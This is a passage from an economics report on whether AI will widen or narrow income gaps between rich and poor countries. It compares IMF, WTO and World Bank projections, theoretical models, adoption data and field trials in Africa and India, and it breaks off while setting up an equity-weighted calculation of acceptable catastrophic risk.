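Because the factors multiply, moderate weaknesses in two of them produce a large gap. In services that countries rarely trade, such as schools, shops and hospitals, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries, and preparedness is 0.77 and 0.35 respectively. Even if everyone had full access, productivity in these services would therefore rise only 32% as much in low-income countries as in the United States. In farming, mining and most manufacturing, the figure is 18%.

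Cerutti and colleagues feed these gains into a model of the world economy in which trade and investment respond. The table shows how much higher GDP is after ten years than it would be without AI. The last column uses the high-productivity case.

| Region | GDP gain, low productivity | GDP gain, high productivity | Share of the American gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% | 100% |
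| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% | 87% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% | 65% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% | 59% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, including Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% | 56% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Rest of the world (mainly low-income) | 0.7% | 2.2% | 41% |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that AI's economic effect in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income ones. The GDP-weighted average gain is about 4.9% for the advanced economies and 2.3% for the two poorest groups. China gains less than its preparedness for AI would suggest because so much of its economy is manufacturing, where fewer jobs are exposed to AI. The method ties gains to exposed jobs, so it could miss gains from AI-controlled robots.

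Limited access to AI would widen the gap. If export controls or shortages halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China, their GDP gains would fall by about one percentage point on average. The United States would then gain more than three times as much as low-income countries. If every poorer country were instead as prepared as the best-prepared member of its group, the gap would narrow but remain large. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, also from the IMF, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that catch-up depends less on access to AI than on capacity.

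### The WTO's four scenarios

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gets a wider range of results because it also considers scenarios in which poor countries close part of the technological gap. In its model (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), AI services take over some tasks from workers and raise productivity. AI also makes trade cheaper, for instance by speeding up customs clearance and translation. The next table shows the projected rise in GDP by 2040 from the *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), again compared with a world without AI.

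| Scenario | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries | Low-income gain as a share of high-income gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up in technology | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 55% |
| Better digital infrastructure and policy | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 90% |
| Better infrastructure, plus catch-up in using AI | 15.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 123% |
| Better infrastructure, plus catch-up in producing AI | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 90% |

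(The figure of 14.1% comes from the WTO's chart. Its text gives 14.4%.)

In the second scenario, less digitally advanced countries close half of their gap in infrastructure and policy. The kind of AI in use also changes. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, by Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, distinguishes "advanced AI", which mostly helps highly skilled workers, from "basic AI", which does more for everyone else. Rich countries gain slightly less in the later scenarios because those scenarios contain more basic AI. If rich countries had kept their original 13.7% gain, the ratio in the second scenario would be 80% instead of 90%.

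Only the third scenario produces catch-up, largely because it assumes that poorer countries move towards the leaders' productivity in the tasks that AI takes over. The model estimates the gains from such progress, but not its likelihood. The totals also changed considerably when the WTO revised its model. In 2024 it projected that AI would raise world trade by 14% by 2040, and a year later it projected 34% to 37%.

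In these simulations, producing AI domestically has little effect on how much a country gains, because countries can import AI services and the industry that produces them stays small relative to the whole economy. The gains come mainly from using AI well, so importers and exporters of AI have similar increases in GDP.

### Dearer capital for late adopters

Late adopters may also grow more slowly before they benefit from AI. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), another IMF working paper, models economies too small to influence world interest rates. In the model, advanced economies with the right skills and institutions adopt AI early and grow faster immediately. In other economies, the cost of capital rises before AI has made firms more productive, which slows growth at first.

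Che and colleagues describe the resulting divergence as temporary but potentially long-lasting. Reforms that raise productivity and improve education lead to earlier adoption and a larger eventual gain. The earlier examples of late catch-up assumed that the poor region kept growing at its baseline rate while it waited. If waiting slows growth, those examples understate how much the region loses by waiting.

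### Why these results may not extend to more powerful AI

The IMF and WTO projections describe much weaker AI than Jones's examples, in which AI adds eight percentage points to annual growth. Spread over 15 years, the WTO's largest gain for rich countries adds about 0.9 points a year. The IMF's high case adds about 0.5 points a year in the United States.

The difference in size also reflects different assumptions about what AI does. In the WTO's simulations, AI takes over about 3% of the tasks of low-skilled workers and 7% to 9% of the tasks of everyone else. The WTO warns that if AI services expanded much further, employment and real wages would fall for medium- and high-skilled workers instead of rising. Cerutti and colleagues treat AI as a rise in productivity and do not model the replacement of workers. In Che and colleagues' model, AI complements highly skilled workers.

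The finding that low-income countries gain roughly half as much as rich ones may not hold for an AI system able to threaten human survival, because such a system could probably do much more of the world's work. The ratio could be higher or lower.

### Losing the advantage of cheap labour

Many poor countries have grown by selling goods that take a lot of labour to make. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how automation could take this advantage away and leave some countries poorer in absolute terms. Their simplest model has one production function for the world:

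Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here L is unskilled labour, K is capital, including the skills of educated workers, and α is the share of world income that goes to capital. The developing country in the model has only labour, so its income depends entirely on the wage. Automation raises α. This increases world output when capital is abundant, but it also gives labour a smaller share of that output. For a small increase in α, the wage falls if

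K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

Suppose automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. If K/L is 3 in the model's units, world output rises by 12%, but the wage and the income of the country that has only labour both fall by 7%. If K/L is 10, capital is plentiful enough that the wage rises by 5%.

The loss may not last, because more productive capital encourages investment. If K/L in the first case grows from 3 to about 5.8, the return on capital falls back to its original level and the wage is 30% higher than before automation. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers always gain in the long run if labour is the only input that cannot be accumulated and the long-run return on capital stays the same. But if production also needs scarce land or minerals, the owners of those resources can capture the gains, and workers may remain worse off.

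AI that saves natural resources could also hurt poor countries. An oil exporter that uses its revenue to buy food would lose income if AI helped the rest of the world burn less oil. Within one country, the government could tax the winners from automation to compensate the losers, but no institution can do this reliably between countries.

Korinek and Stiglitz leave open whether AI will replace labour. A tool that helps a nurse or a mechanic do more could increase the demand for workers, and developing countries could try to steer technology towards such tools. They also think countries such as China, whose economies no longer depend on cheap labour, may be among the winners.

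### Why full automation could end catch-up

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers what would happen if machines could do all work. For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and production methods raises output a lot. If machines no longer needed workers, a country's idle labour would not make machines more productive there than elsewhere.

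In the simplest version of full automation, output is proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

growth = s × A − depreciation

Here s is the share of output that a country invests, and A is output per unit of capital. Two countries with the same s and A grow at the same rate, even if one is much poorer. The ratio of their incomes per person equals the ratio of their capital per person, and it stays constant. If a poor country had a tenth of a rich country's income but only a twentieth of its capital, the income gap would widen from tenfold to twentyfold during automation and then stay there.

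In this example, incomes grow by the same percentage everywhere after the transition, so the end of catch-up would not by itself mean that the poor gain less from each further year of AI. But the poor country loses the catch-up that baseline growth would have brought. Divergence would continue if the rich invested a larger share of their income or earned higher returns, and Trammell and Patel think wealthy investors will probably do both.

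Natural resources would give poor countries only limited help. Some Gulf states already use their oil to attract data centres. But these resources account for only about 5% of world income, so even if poor countries owned all of them, their share of income would probably stay near 5% for a long time. Foreign investors also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

### When AI replaces educated workers first

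AI may replace office workers long before robots replace farm and factory workers. Under the Heckscher–Ohlin model, a textbook theory of trade, this could narrow the wage gap between countries. In this model, countries export goods that use the resources they have in abundance, and in the model's simplest version, trade equalises the pay of similar workers everywhere. If AI makes educated work cheap, educated workers' pay falls and manual workers' pay rises. Because poor countries have relatively few educated workers, average wages in rich and poor countries then converge.

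Incomes can still diverge, because AI's owners also earn profits. Suppose 15% of people live in a rich North, where 80% of workers are educated, and the rest live in a South, where 20% of workers are educated. Educated work earns 60% of world income, and AI can do the same work as an educated person. Before AI, the average northerner earns about twice as much as the average southerner. If enough AI is added that educated and manual workers earn the same, average wages are equal in both regions, but AI's owners receive 44% of world income.

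| | Share of AI owned by the South | Northern income relative to southern income | Rise in southern income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 2.0 | – |
| After AI | 20% | 4.3 | 68% |
| After AI | 59% | 2.0 | 120% |
| After AI | 85% (its share of population) | 1.0 | 152% |

Under these assumptions, the South has to own more than half of the world's AI to stop the gap from growing. The example exaggerates how far trade equalises wages, and differences in education explain only part of the income gap between countries. The example also assumes that AI's owners can charge the full wage of the worker it replaces. If competition between AI companies pushed prices down to the cost of running the systems, most of the gains would go to users instead.

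Which countries a model predicts will gain depends on which workers AI replaces. Cerutti and colleagues cite an earlier model by Alonso and colleagues in which robots replace unskilled workers. In that model, the gap between countries widens, and GDP can fall in developing ones.

### How a delay becomes a lasting gap

Rich and poor countries can diverge simply because poor countries adopt AI later, even without falling wages or foreign ownership, according to Latham-Proença (2026) in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

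In this model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The accompanying post, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces earns $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker earns $2,000. Poor countries also face higher interest rates, less reliable electricity and a shortage of engineers. As machines get cheaper, poor countries reach the same level of automation later:

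lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. Latham-Proença also uses ten years as the central estimate because recent technologies took six to eight years longer to reach poor countries than rich ones, and poor countries then used them less.

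In the central scenario, AI raises annual growth in rich countries from 2% to 18% over 15 years, and developing countries get the same boost ten years later. While growth is accelerating, a fixed delay produces a widening gap. By year 25, incomes in developing countries are about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay:

e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

With these settings, AI makes developing countries about 2.8 times richer after 25 years than they would otherwise have been, and rich countries about 14 times richer. From then on, AI adds the same amount to growth everywhere, so the gap it has opened stays constant.

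The next table applies the same formula to other assumptions in the note, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Income without the delay, relative to income with it |
|---|---|
| Central case | 5.0 |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 |
| Lag of 20 years | 25 |
| AI automates only half of the remaining human tasks | 1.8 |
| Full automation brings 10% growth | 2.2 |
| Full automation brings 30% growth | 16 |

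The central growth rate of 18% comes from another theoretical simulation, and Latham-Proença does not present it as a forecast. The note also leaves out trade, capital flows, migration and the ownership of AI, any of which could narrow or widen the gap. Its mechanism is more convincing than its numbers, because almost any delay matters when growth is speeding up.

After year 25, the gap could stay constant, close as the boost fades, keep growing, or close because poor countries start to grow faster than rich ones. Coefficient Giving accepts that if people could be confident of rapid catch-up by default, the right policy would be to accelerate AI. The post argues against relying on this, because such catch-up requires growth to come from ideas anyone can copy, not from expensive machines.

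### The case for rapid catch-up

Optimists expect AI to supply some of the expertise that poor countries lack. Cheap advice could add more where there are few doctors, engineers or experienced managers than in a city full of specialists. The WTO's third scenario is a simplified version of this argument, which the WTO attributes to the economists David Autor and Richard Baldwin. They think middle-skill workers and poorer countries can gain more because they start further from the best available methods.

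AI could also make services easier to sell abroad. Translation and automation tools could help an accountant in Nairobi compete for work in London without moving there. Baldwin and Jonathan Dingel call this "telemigration". The WTO notes that telemigration could push down wages in rich countries and lead their governments to restrict imports of services.

Falling AI prices would spread the gains more widely. Poor countries can use AI without building it, and competition could reduce what they pay. Cerutti and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released an advanced model that reportedly used less computing power and weaker chips than its rivals. They also note that Kenya's M-Pesa service brought mobile payments to people who had never had access to a bank branch, so poor infrastructure does not always mean late adoption. Coefficient Giving argues that even if AI is cheap,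 people will still need money to buy the machines and medicines it helps produce.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes much faster catch-up in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In this "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year. Half of the growth would come from better, AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the spread of new technologies, including medical ones. Sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current income per person within five to ten years. Amodei presents this as a goal and does not expect it to happen by default.

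How quickly such growth would close income gaps depends on how fast rich countries grow. In the two-region example, the poor region starts with a tenth of the rich region's income and grows at 20% a year. It would catch up in about 23 years if the rich region grew at 10%, but would take 115 years if the rich region grew at 18%, as in Latham-Proença's scenario.

Amodei cites East Asia as a precedent for growth from better decisions. Several economies there grew at around 10% a year for long periods, largely by exporting manufactured goods, a path that Korinek and Stiglitz think automation may close. AI advisers could help a government choose better policies, but they could not by themselves create foreign demand for its workers. The half of the growth that comes from new technology depends less on exports, because better crops, cheaper energy and the end of malaria would raise productivity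 even in a country that sold little abroad.

### Capital, ownership and export prices

Optimists and pessimists differ partly over where new machines will go. If factories no longer need skilled workers, investors could build factories wherever land and energy are cheap, including in poor countries. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile. But during the transition to full automation, the highest returns may be in countries that already have power plants, supply chains and reliable courts. Coefficient Giving expects capital to flow from poor countries to rich ones in this period. This is consistent with the model of Che and colleagues, in which the cost of capital rises.

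Even an investment boom would not necessarily make local people much richer. GDP counts what a country produces, including the profits that foreign owners take home. Suppose a foreign-owned automated plant adds $100 million to a country's GDP but pays $20 million in local wages, taxes and rent. GDP rises five times as much as local people's income. The IMF model has no foreign ownership, and the WTO's projections are for GDP, so both could overstate how much residents of poor countries gain. The growth rates in the formula for acceptable risk should refer to what those residents can consume.

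Local bottlenecks also affect how long the lag lasts. If high machine costs are the only obstacle, faster AI progress shortens it. In Latham-Proença's formula, if machine costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag falls from ten years to five, and the final gap falls from fivefold to about twofold. But faster AI progress may not bring power lines, ports and trained technicians any sooner. AI could help with the planning and building, but the work would still need funding.

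Changes in export prices could affect poor countries' gains from AI as much as changes in productivity. In the data that Cerutti and colleagues use, low-income countries export about a third of their GDP. If AI cut the price of those exports by 10% relative to imports, these countries would lose income equal to about 3.3% of GDP, more than the 2.7% gain in the IMF's high case. A 10% rise would more than double that gain. In the IMF model, currency movements suggest a modest benefit, because rich countries' currencies lose some value against those of poor countries. Korinek and Stiglitz expect relative prices to move against poor countries if AI reduces the demand for labour or raw materials.

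Much therefore depends on whether robots improve as quickly as software. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument changes substantially if AI automates only cognitive work, since poor countries could then specialise in physical work and export the products. This case matters for catastrophic risk because an AI could design a pathogen or disable a power grid without being able to harvest coffee or sew shirts, so dangerous AI could arrive while the world still needed billions of manual workers. Their wages might then rise as cognitive work became cheaper, even if most of AI's profits went to owners in rich countries.

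## What adoption data, past convergence and field trials show

Models give different predictions about which countries AI will make richer, but some evidence already exists. Companies and international organisations track who uses AI, economic history shows how earlier technologies affected poor countries, and field trials measure what happens when people in those countries receive an AI tool. Most of this evidence concerns use, skills or output, and must be converted into effects on income before it can be used to estimate acceptable risk.

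### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in each period from anonymised data on its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The table uses Microsoft (2026) for 2025, a second Microsoft (2026) report for the first quarter of 2026, and a Chinese news story, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), for the second quarter. The Global North consists mostly of rich countries and the Global South of poorer ones.

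| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Southern rate as a share of the Northern rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The gap in use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has barely changed. If use in the South keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 rate around late 2028, a lag of about three and a half years. Latham-Proença's model assumes a ten-year lag, but that is for automating jobs, which takes much more than using a chatbot.

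The poorest countries are much further behind. World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Many people in low-income countries are offline, so the gap among all adults is even larger. (The estimates come from web traffic, which undercounts users in China and may count one person with several devices more than once.)

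In *The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But those countries have about 85% of the world's people, so someone in a rich country is about 2.4 times as likely to use AI as someone in a developing one. UNDP warns that AI is already disrupting poor countries, many of which lack the infrastructure and skills to benefit from it.

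Use of Anthropic's Claude models has become slightly more concentrated among countries. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), the 20 countries with the most use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted usage in February 2026, up from 45% in an earlier sample. Anthropic also finds that 1% higher GDP per person goes with about 0.7% more use. By that relationship, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much per person.

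Income explains only part of the variation in AI adoption between countries. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, uses Anthropic's own data to show that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries. The kinds of jobs people do may matter more. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) compares Claude use in 101 countries with an index of how much of each country's work people could delegate to AI, and finds a correlation of 0.86. Middle-income countries use Claude about as much as the index predicts. If jobs determine use, cheaper subscriptions and better internet access will not close the gap by themselves.

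The World Bank finds that the poorest countries use AI less than their mix of jobs would suggest. Internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income ones, but the share of jobs suited to AI is only three times as high. The World Bank attributes the difference to firms and people being less ready to use AI productively. *The Delegation Divide* finds no such shortfall, but it measures gaps in standard deviations instead of ratios and covers a different product. It also uses Claude models to rate the jobs, which could inflate the correlation.

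The gap between firms is smaller. In a World Bank survey, about 20% of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents and automated workflows, which change more of how a firm operates, the figures were 10% and 24%. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed.

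### What the figures on jobs and use leave out

Poor countries look much better placed in estimates of what AI could do to existing jobs. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, nearly as large a share as the 18.7% in high-income countries.

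These figures describe potential. A clerk whose job AI could improve gains nothing if the electricity is unreliable or the employer won't reorganise the work. The estimates are also based on today's tasks and AI abilities, so they leave out more capable robots.

Usage data have a similar limitation. Microsoft's measure counts a student who asks one question and an accountant who uses AI all day as one user each. Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in the lowest-income countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that people in lower-income regions are also more likely to see AI as a tool for learning and entrepreneurship. These uses could raise incomes years later, but usage data cannot show whether they do.

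Early adopters may also gain a lasting advantage. In Anthropic's data, people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations. They may have learned from experience, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

### Early effects on output and employment

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), looks for effects of AI on economic output in 16 industries across 56 economies. If AI was already raising output, growth from 2022 to 2023 should have been especially strong in knowledge-intensive industries in countries that score high on the IMF's index of preparedness for AI.

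The BIS paper finds this pattern and concludes that AI could widen income gaps in the near term. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late November 2022, which left firms little time to reorganise around it. Knowledge industries in well-prepared countries might also have grown faster even without AI, for instance because they recovered differently from the pandemic. The method compares industries with one another, so it cannot show how much AI added to a whole country's income.

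The result agrees with the IMF's projections, but the two are not fully independent because both treat exposure to AI and national preparedness as the main sources of gains.

Lower adoption has so far protected many workers in poor countries. The World Bank reports that after ChatGPT's release, online job postings for work that AI can easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries but only slightly elsewhere, where the drop was not statistically significant. South Asia is a partial exception, since monthly job listings there fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace.

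Even a few lost jobs could matter if they are in a country's fastest-growing industries. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

Some countries earn money from AI without using much of it. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods, such as electronics and parts for data centres. Among them, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand export the most. Almost none of these exports come from low-income countries, so this trade does little for the world's poorest people.

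In the World Bank's most optimistic projection for the 2020s, AI raises annual potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. Poorer economies would still grow faster, but AI would add three times as much to growth in rich ones, and acceptable risk depends on that added growth.

### How fast poor countries were catching up

Economists usually test for catch-up by comparing each country's growth with its initial income:

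growth = a − β × ln(initial income)

A positive β means that poorer countries grow faster. Trammell and Patel describe catch-up by the poorest countries as a pattern of the past 75 years, but in this test, which counts every country equally, it begins only around 2000. The economists Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You estimated that incomes diverged at about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015.

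At that rate of catch-up, with β at 0.7%, a country with a tenth of another's income grows about 1.6 percentage points faster, and a tenfold gap takes about a century to shrink to roughly threefold. If the rich country grows at 2%, the poor one grows at 3.6%, just below the 3.7% crossover in the earlier example of baseline growth, in which AI lifts everyone's growth to 10%. Based on that record, counting everyone equally would hardly change the acceptable risk.

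Many countries have since fallen short of even that pace. In June 2026, the World Bank reported that nearly half of developing economies had not narrowed the income gap since 2019, according to Tribune's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a 'lost decade'* (2026). It expected a quarter of developing economies, and a third of low-income ones, to be poorer at the end of 2026 than in 2019. Excluding China and India, developing countries' average income relative to advanced economies' will not recover to its pre-pandemic level until after 2028.

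These figures are mostly by country, whereas equity weights apply to people. India has more people than all the low-income countries combined, so its growth should heavily influence any estimate of baseline growth for the world's poor. Treating poor countries as a single region poorly describes a world in which India catches up and dozens of smaller countries do not.

The World Bank blames the slowdown on debt, weak investment and repeated global shocks. Low baseline growth could justify accepting a higher risk, but a country whose government cannot borrow to build power lines is also less likely to get the full benefit of AI.

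### How quickly earlier technologies spread

The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach poor countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20. ChatGPT spread much faster, and middle-income countries generated half of its traffic within six months of its launch. But about three-quarters of the world's people live in those countries, and the figure doesn't cover low-income countries.

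Past adoption also helps predict which countries will be slow to adopt AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites research showing that adoption delays differ by decades even among advanced economies, and that countries quick to adopt one technology tend to be quick to adopt the next. AI depends on electricity, computers and internet access, so countries that lack them are at a disadvantage even if the software is free.

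Income gaps between countries may not shrink even if new technologies reach poor countries sooner. Over the past two centuries, the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in poor countries shortened, but differences in how intensively countries used new technologies grew. For example, a country with a few hundred tractors counts as having adopted the tractor, even if most of its farmers still work by hand.

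### Why technology can spread without catch-up

Imam and Temple examine why access to technology often fails to close the productivity gap. They divide countries into four groups by capital, by human capital (mainly schooling) and by total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of capital and labour). They track movements between groups over 1,097 five-year periods. If a country in the lowest group has probability p of leaving it in any five-year period, it takes an average of 5/p years to leave.

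The table gives their average times, with the five-year probabilities those times imply.

| Measure | Average time to leave the lowest group | Chance of leaving in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 16 years | 31% |
| Human capital | 32 years | 16% |
| Productivity | 44 years | 11% |
| Productivity, countries with below-median human capital | 79 years | 6% |
| Productivity, countries with above-median human capital | 28 years | 18% |

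Poor countries have therefore found it easier to acquire machines and schooling than to become more productive with them. Schooling explains only a modest part of the productivity gap at any one time, but countries with more of it leave the lowest group much sooner. Schooling may be a marker for other strengths, such as good management, finance and government, and Imam and Temple do not claim that it causes countries to leave sooner.

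Many tractors in sub-Saharan Africa stood idle because farmers lacked fuel, credit and repair shops. Mobile phones were more successful in the Indian state of Kerala, where fishermen used them to compare prices at different markets before deciding where to land their catch. The phones removed the main obstacle, a lack of information, and needed little else to be useful.

By this reasoning, AI is less likely to promote catch-up if it mainly helps existing experts than if it supplies missing skills. The historical record cannot show which effect will dominate, because an AI system might teach its owner to repair it, which a tractor could not do.

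Technology can also improve lives without producing much growth. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families cope with sudden losses of income, but evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. Rethink Priorities expects many AI applications in health and farming to follow the same pattern.

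Such gains still count in determining the acceptable risk, which depends on wellbeing rather than productivity itself. A family that avoids hunger after a bad harvest is better off even if GDP hardly changes. But these benefits are likely to be far smaller than those from the sustained growth of 10% a year in Jones's examples.

### Field trials in poor countries

Adoption data mix the effect of AI with the characteristics of the people who choose to use it. Randomised trials separate the two by assigning the tool at random. The table summarises four trials and a large comparison of clinicians.

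| Place and tool | Design and sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, business adviser | 640 small business owners, over five months. Some got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. | No clear average effect. Performance rose about 15% for stronger businesses and fell about 8% for weaker ones. |
| Nigeria, English tutoring | Several hundred secondary students. One group attended six weeks of after-school sessions with an AI tutor and a teacher. | English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. |
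| Ghana, maths tutoring | About 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. One group had an extra hour a week with the tutor for eight months. | Maths scores rose by 0.37 standard deviations. |
| India, monsoon forecasts | Farmers in 250 villages. Some villages received a forecast of when the rains would start. | Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted about a fifth less land. |
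| Kenya, clinical decision support | 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians with and without an AI assistant. | Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. |

The Kenyan business trial is the most relevant to income because it measured sales and profits. The World Bank reports that owners with fewer business skills were more likely to follow the AI adviser's generic advice even when it did not suit their business, while stronger performers drew out more tailored suggestions. When an adviser covers every part of a business, users have to judge which advice is good. AI has sometimes narrowed skill gaps on simpler tasks, as when a navigation system reduced the productivity gap between high- and low-skilled taxi drivers by 14%.

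The tutoring gains are large for education programmes. An improvement of 0.23 standard deviations would move an average student ahead of about 59% of the comparison group, and 0.37 would move them ahead of about 64%. But students with the AI tutor also got more teaching time, so the trials do not isolate the effect of AI. An hour a week with a human tutor or a good textbook might have produced some of the same gain.

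Researchers often translate such results into years of schooling, which can mislead. The Ghanaian gain equals about one year of learning, but researchers in Nigeria equated their smaller gain with one and a half to two years, because students there normally learn so little in a year. Costs are easier to compare, and the Ghanaian tutor, Rori, costs about $5 per student to run.

In the Kenyan clinics, independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found fewer errors when clinicians had the assistant, but patients were not clearly more likely to say they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study needs many patients, or a serious illness, to detect an effect on health. Another Kenyan health service, PROMPTS, answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought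 care more often.

Such evidence remains rare. Only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank. Tools that work well in the laboratory can fail in a clinic. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the lighting differed from that in its training images.

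The Indian trial shows that forecasts can change important decisions, but its forecast came from an older statistical method, not a modern AI model. AI could make such forecasts cheaper and more accurate. The effect on income would still depend on the weather and on whether farmers could act on the information, since a farmer with no savings or credit cannot plant more in response to a favorable forecast.

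More recent evidence suggests that knowing how to use AI matters as much as having it. In an experiment with more than 500 start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, the firms that learned how other businesses had used AI successfully found 44% more uses for it, and their revenue almost doubled. Start-ups can change how they work more easily than most businesses, so we should not expect the same result for a market trader or an established factory.

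The Kenyan business and Nigerian tutoring trials used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. Better models might give weaker business owners more suitable advice, but the owners would still need customers, credit and a working phone.

### From a successful trial to national income

A large gain in one task can have a small effect on a whole economy. A rough formula is

rise in national output = gain in the task × the task's share of output × share of that work using AI

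If AI raises productivity by 15% in tasks that make up 10% of the economy, and a fifth of that work uses AI, national output rises by only 0.3%. The effect would be larger if AI led to new products or let efficient firms expand, and smaller if one business took customers from another, which could appear as a gain in a trial that follows individual businesses.

Education takes even longer to affect national income. Suppose AI tutoring gave every pupil the equivalent of one more year of school, and this raised their pay by 10% for life. Ten years after the first tutored pupils started work, those who had been tutored would make up about a fifth of the workforce. Average pay would be about 2% higher, which adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

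Benefits may also go mainly to people who are already better off. In Nigeria, the students with the highest initial scores gained most from tutoring, although girls gained more than boys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current systems mainly benefit high-income workers in cognitive jobs. People who help build AI do not always share in the profits. In 2023, some Kenyan workers who labelled data for leading AI models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, compared with a national minimum wage of about $1.20.

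Suppose a stronger business owner earns four times as much as a weaker one, and their incomes change by the percentages found in the Kenyan trial. Their combined income rises by about 10%. Under log utility, however, their average wellbeing rises by less than it would if each got a 3% raise, because the poorer owner's income falls.

The same problem affects national growth rates. Suppose the richest fifth of a country's people earn half its income and receive all the gains from AI. If national income rises by 10%, theirs rises by 20% and everyone else's stays the same. The proportional gain averaged across all people is then 4%, which is the value of g to use in the rule for small gains at η = 1.

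## Acceptable risk under projected divergence, catch-up and sharing of gains

The WTO's projections cover the whole world by income group, which makes them convenient to put into the rule for acceptable risk. Suppose the world faces a one-time choice. AI either kills everyone at the outset or raises incomes at once, and permanently, by the amounts the WTO projects for 2040. The break-even point is then

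acceptable risk = average gain / (average v + average gain)

Gains are again measured in wellbeing. The equity-weighted test at η = 1 averages them over people, while the unweighted test averages them over dollars of income, using the fixed Negishi weights described earlier.

### Incomes, populations and projected gains

The 2024 populations come from the World Bank's *Population, Total for Low Income Countries*, *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* and *Population, Total for High Income Countries*. High-income countries had a combined income of $71.8 trillion that year, according to the World Bank's *Gross National Income for High Income Countries*, or about $50,600 per person. The calculation uses averages of about $6,500 for middle-income countries and $800 for low-income countries. It treats income as consumption and sets v at 6 in high-income countries.

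| | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 17.4% | 73.4% | 9.2% |
| Income per person | $50,600 | $6,500 | $800 |
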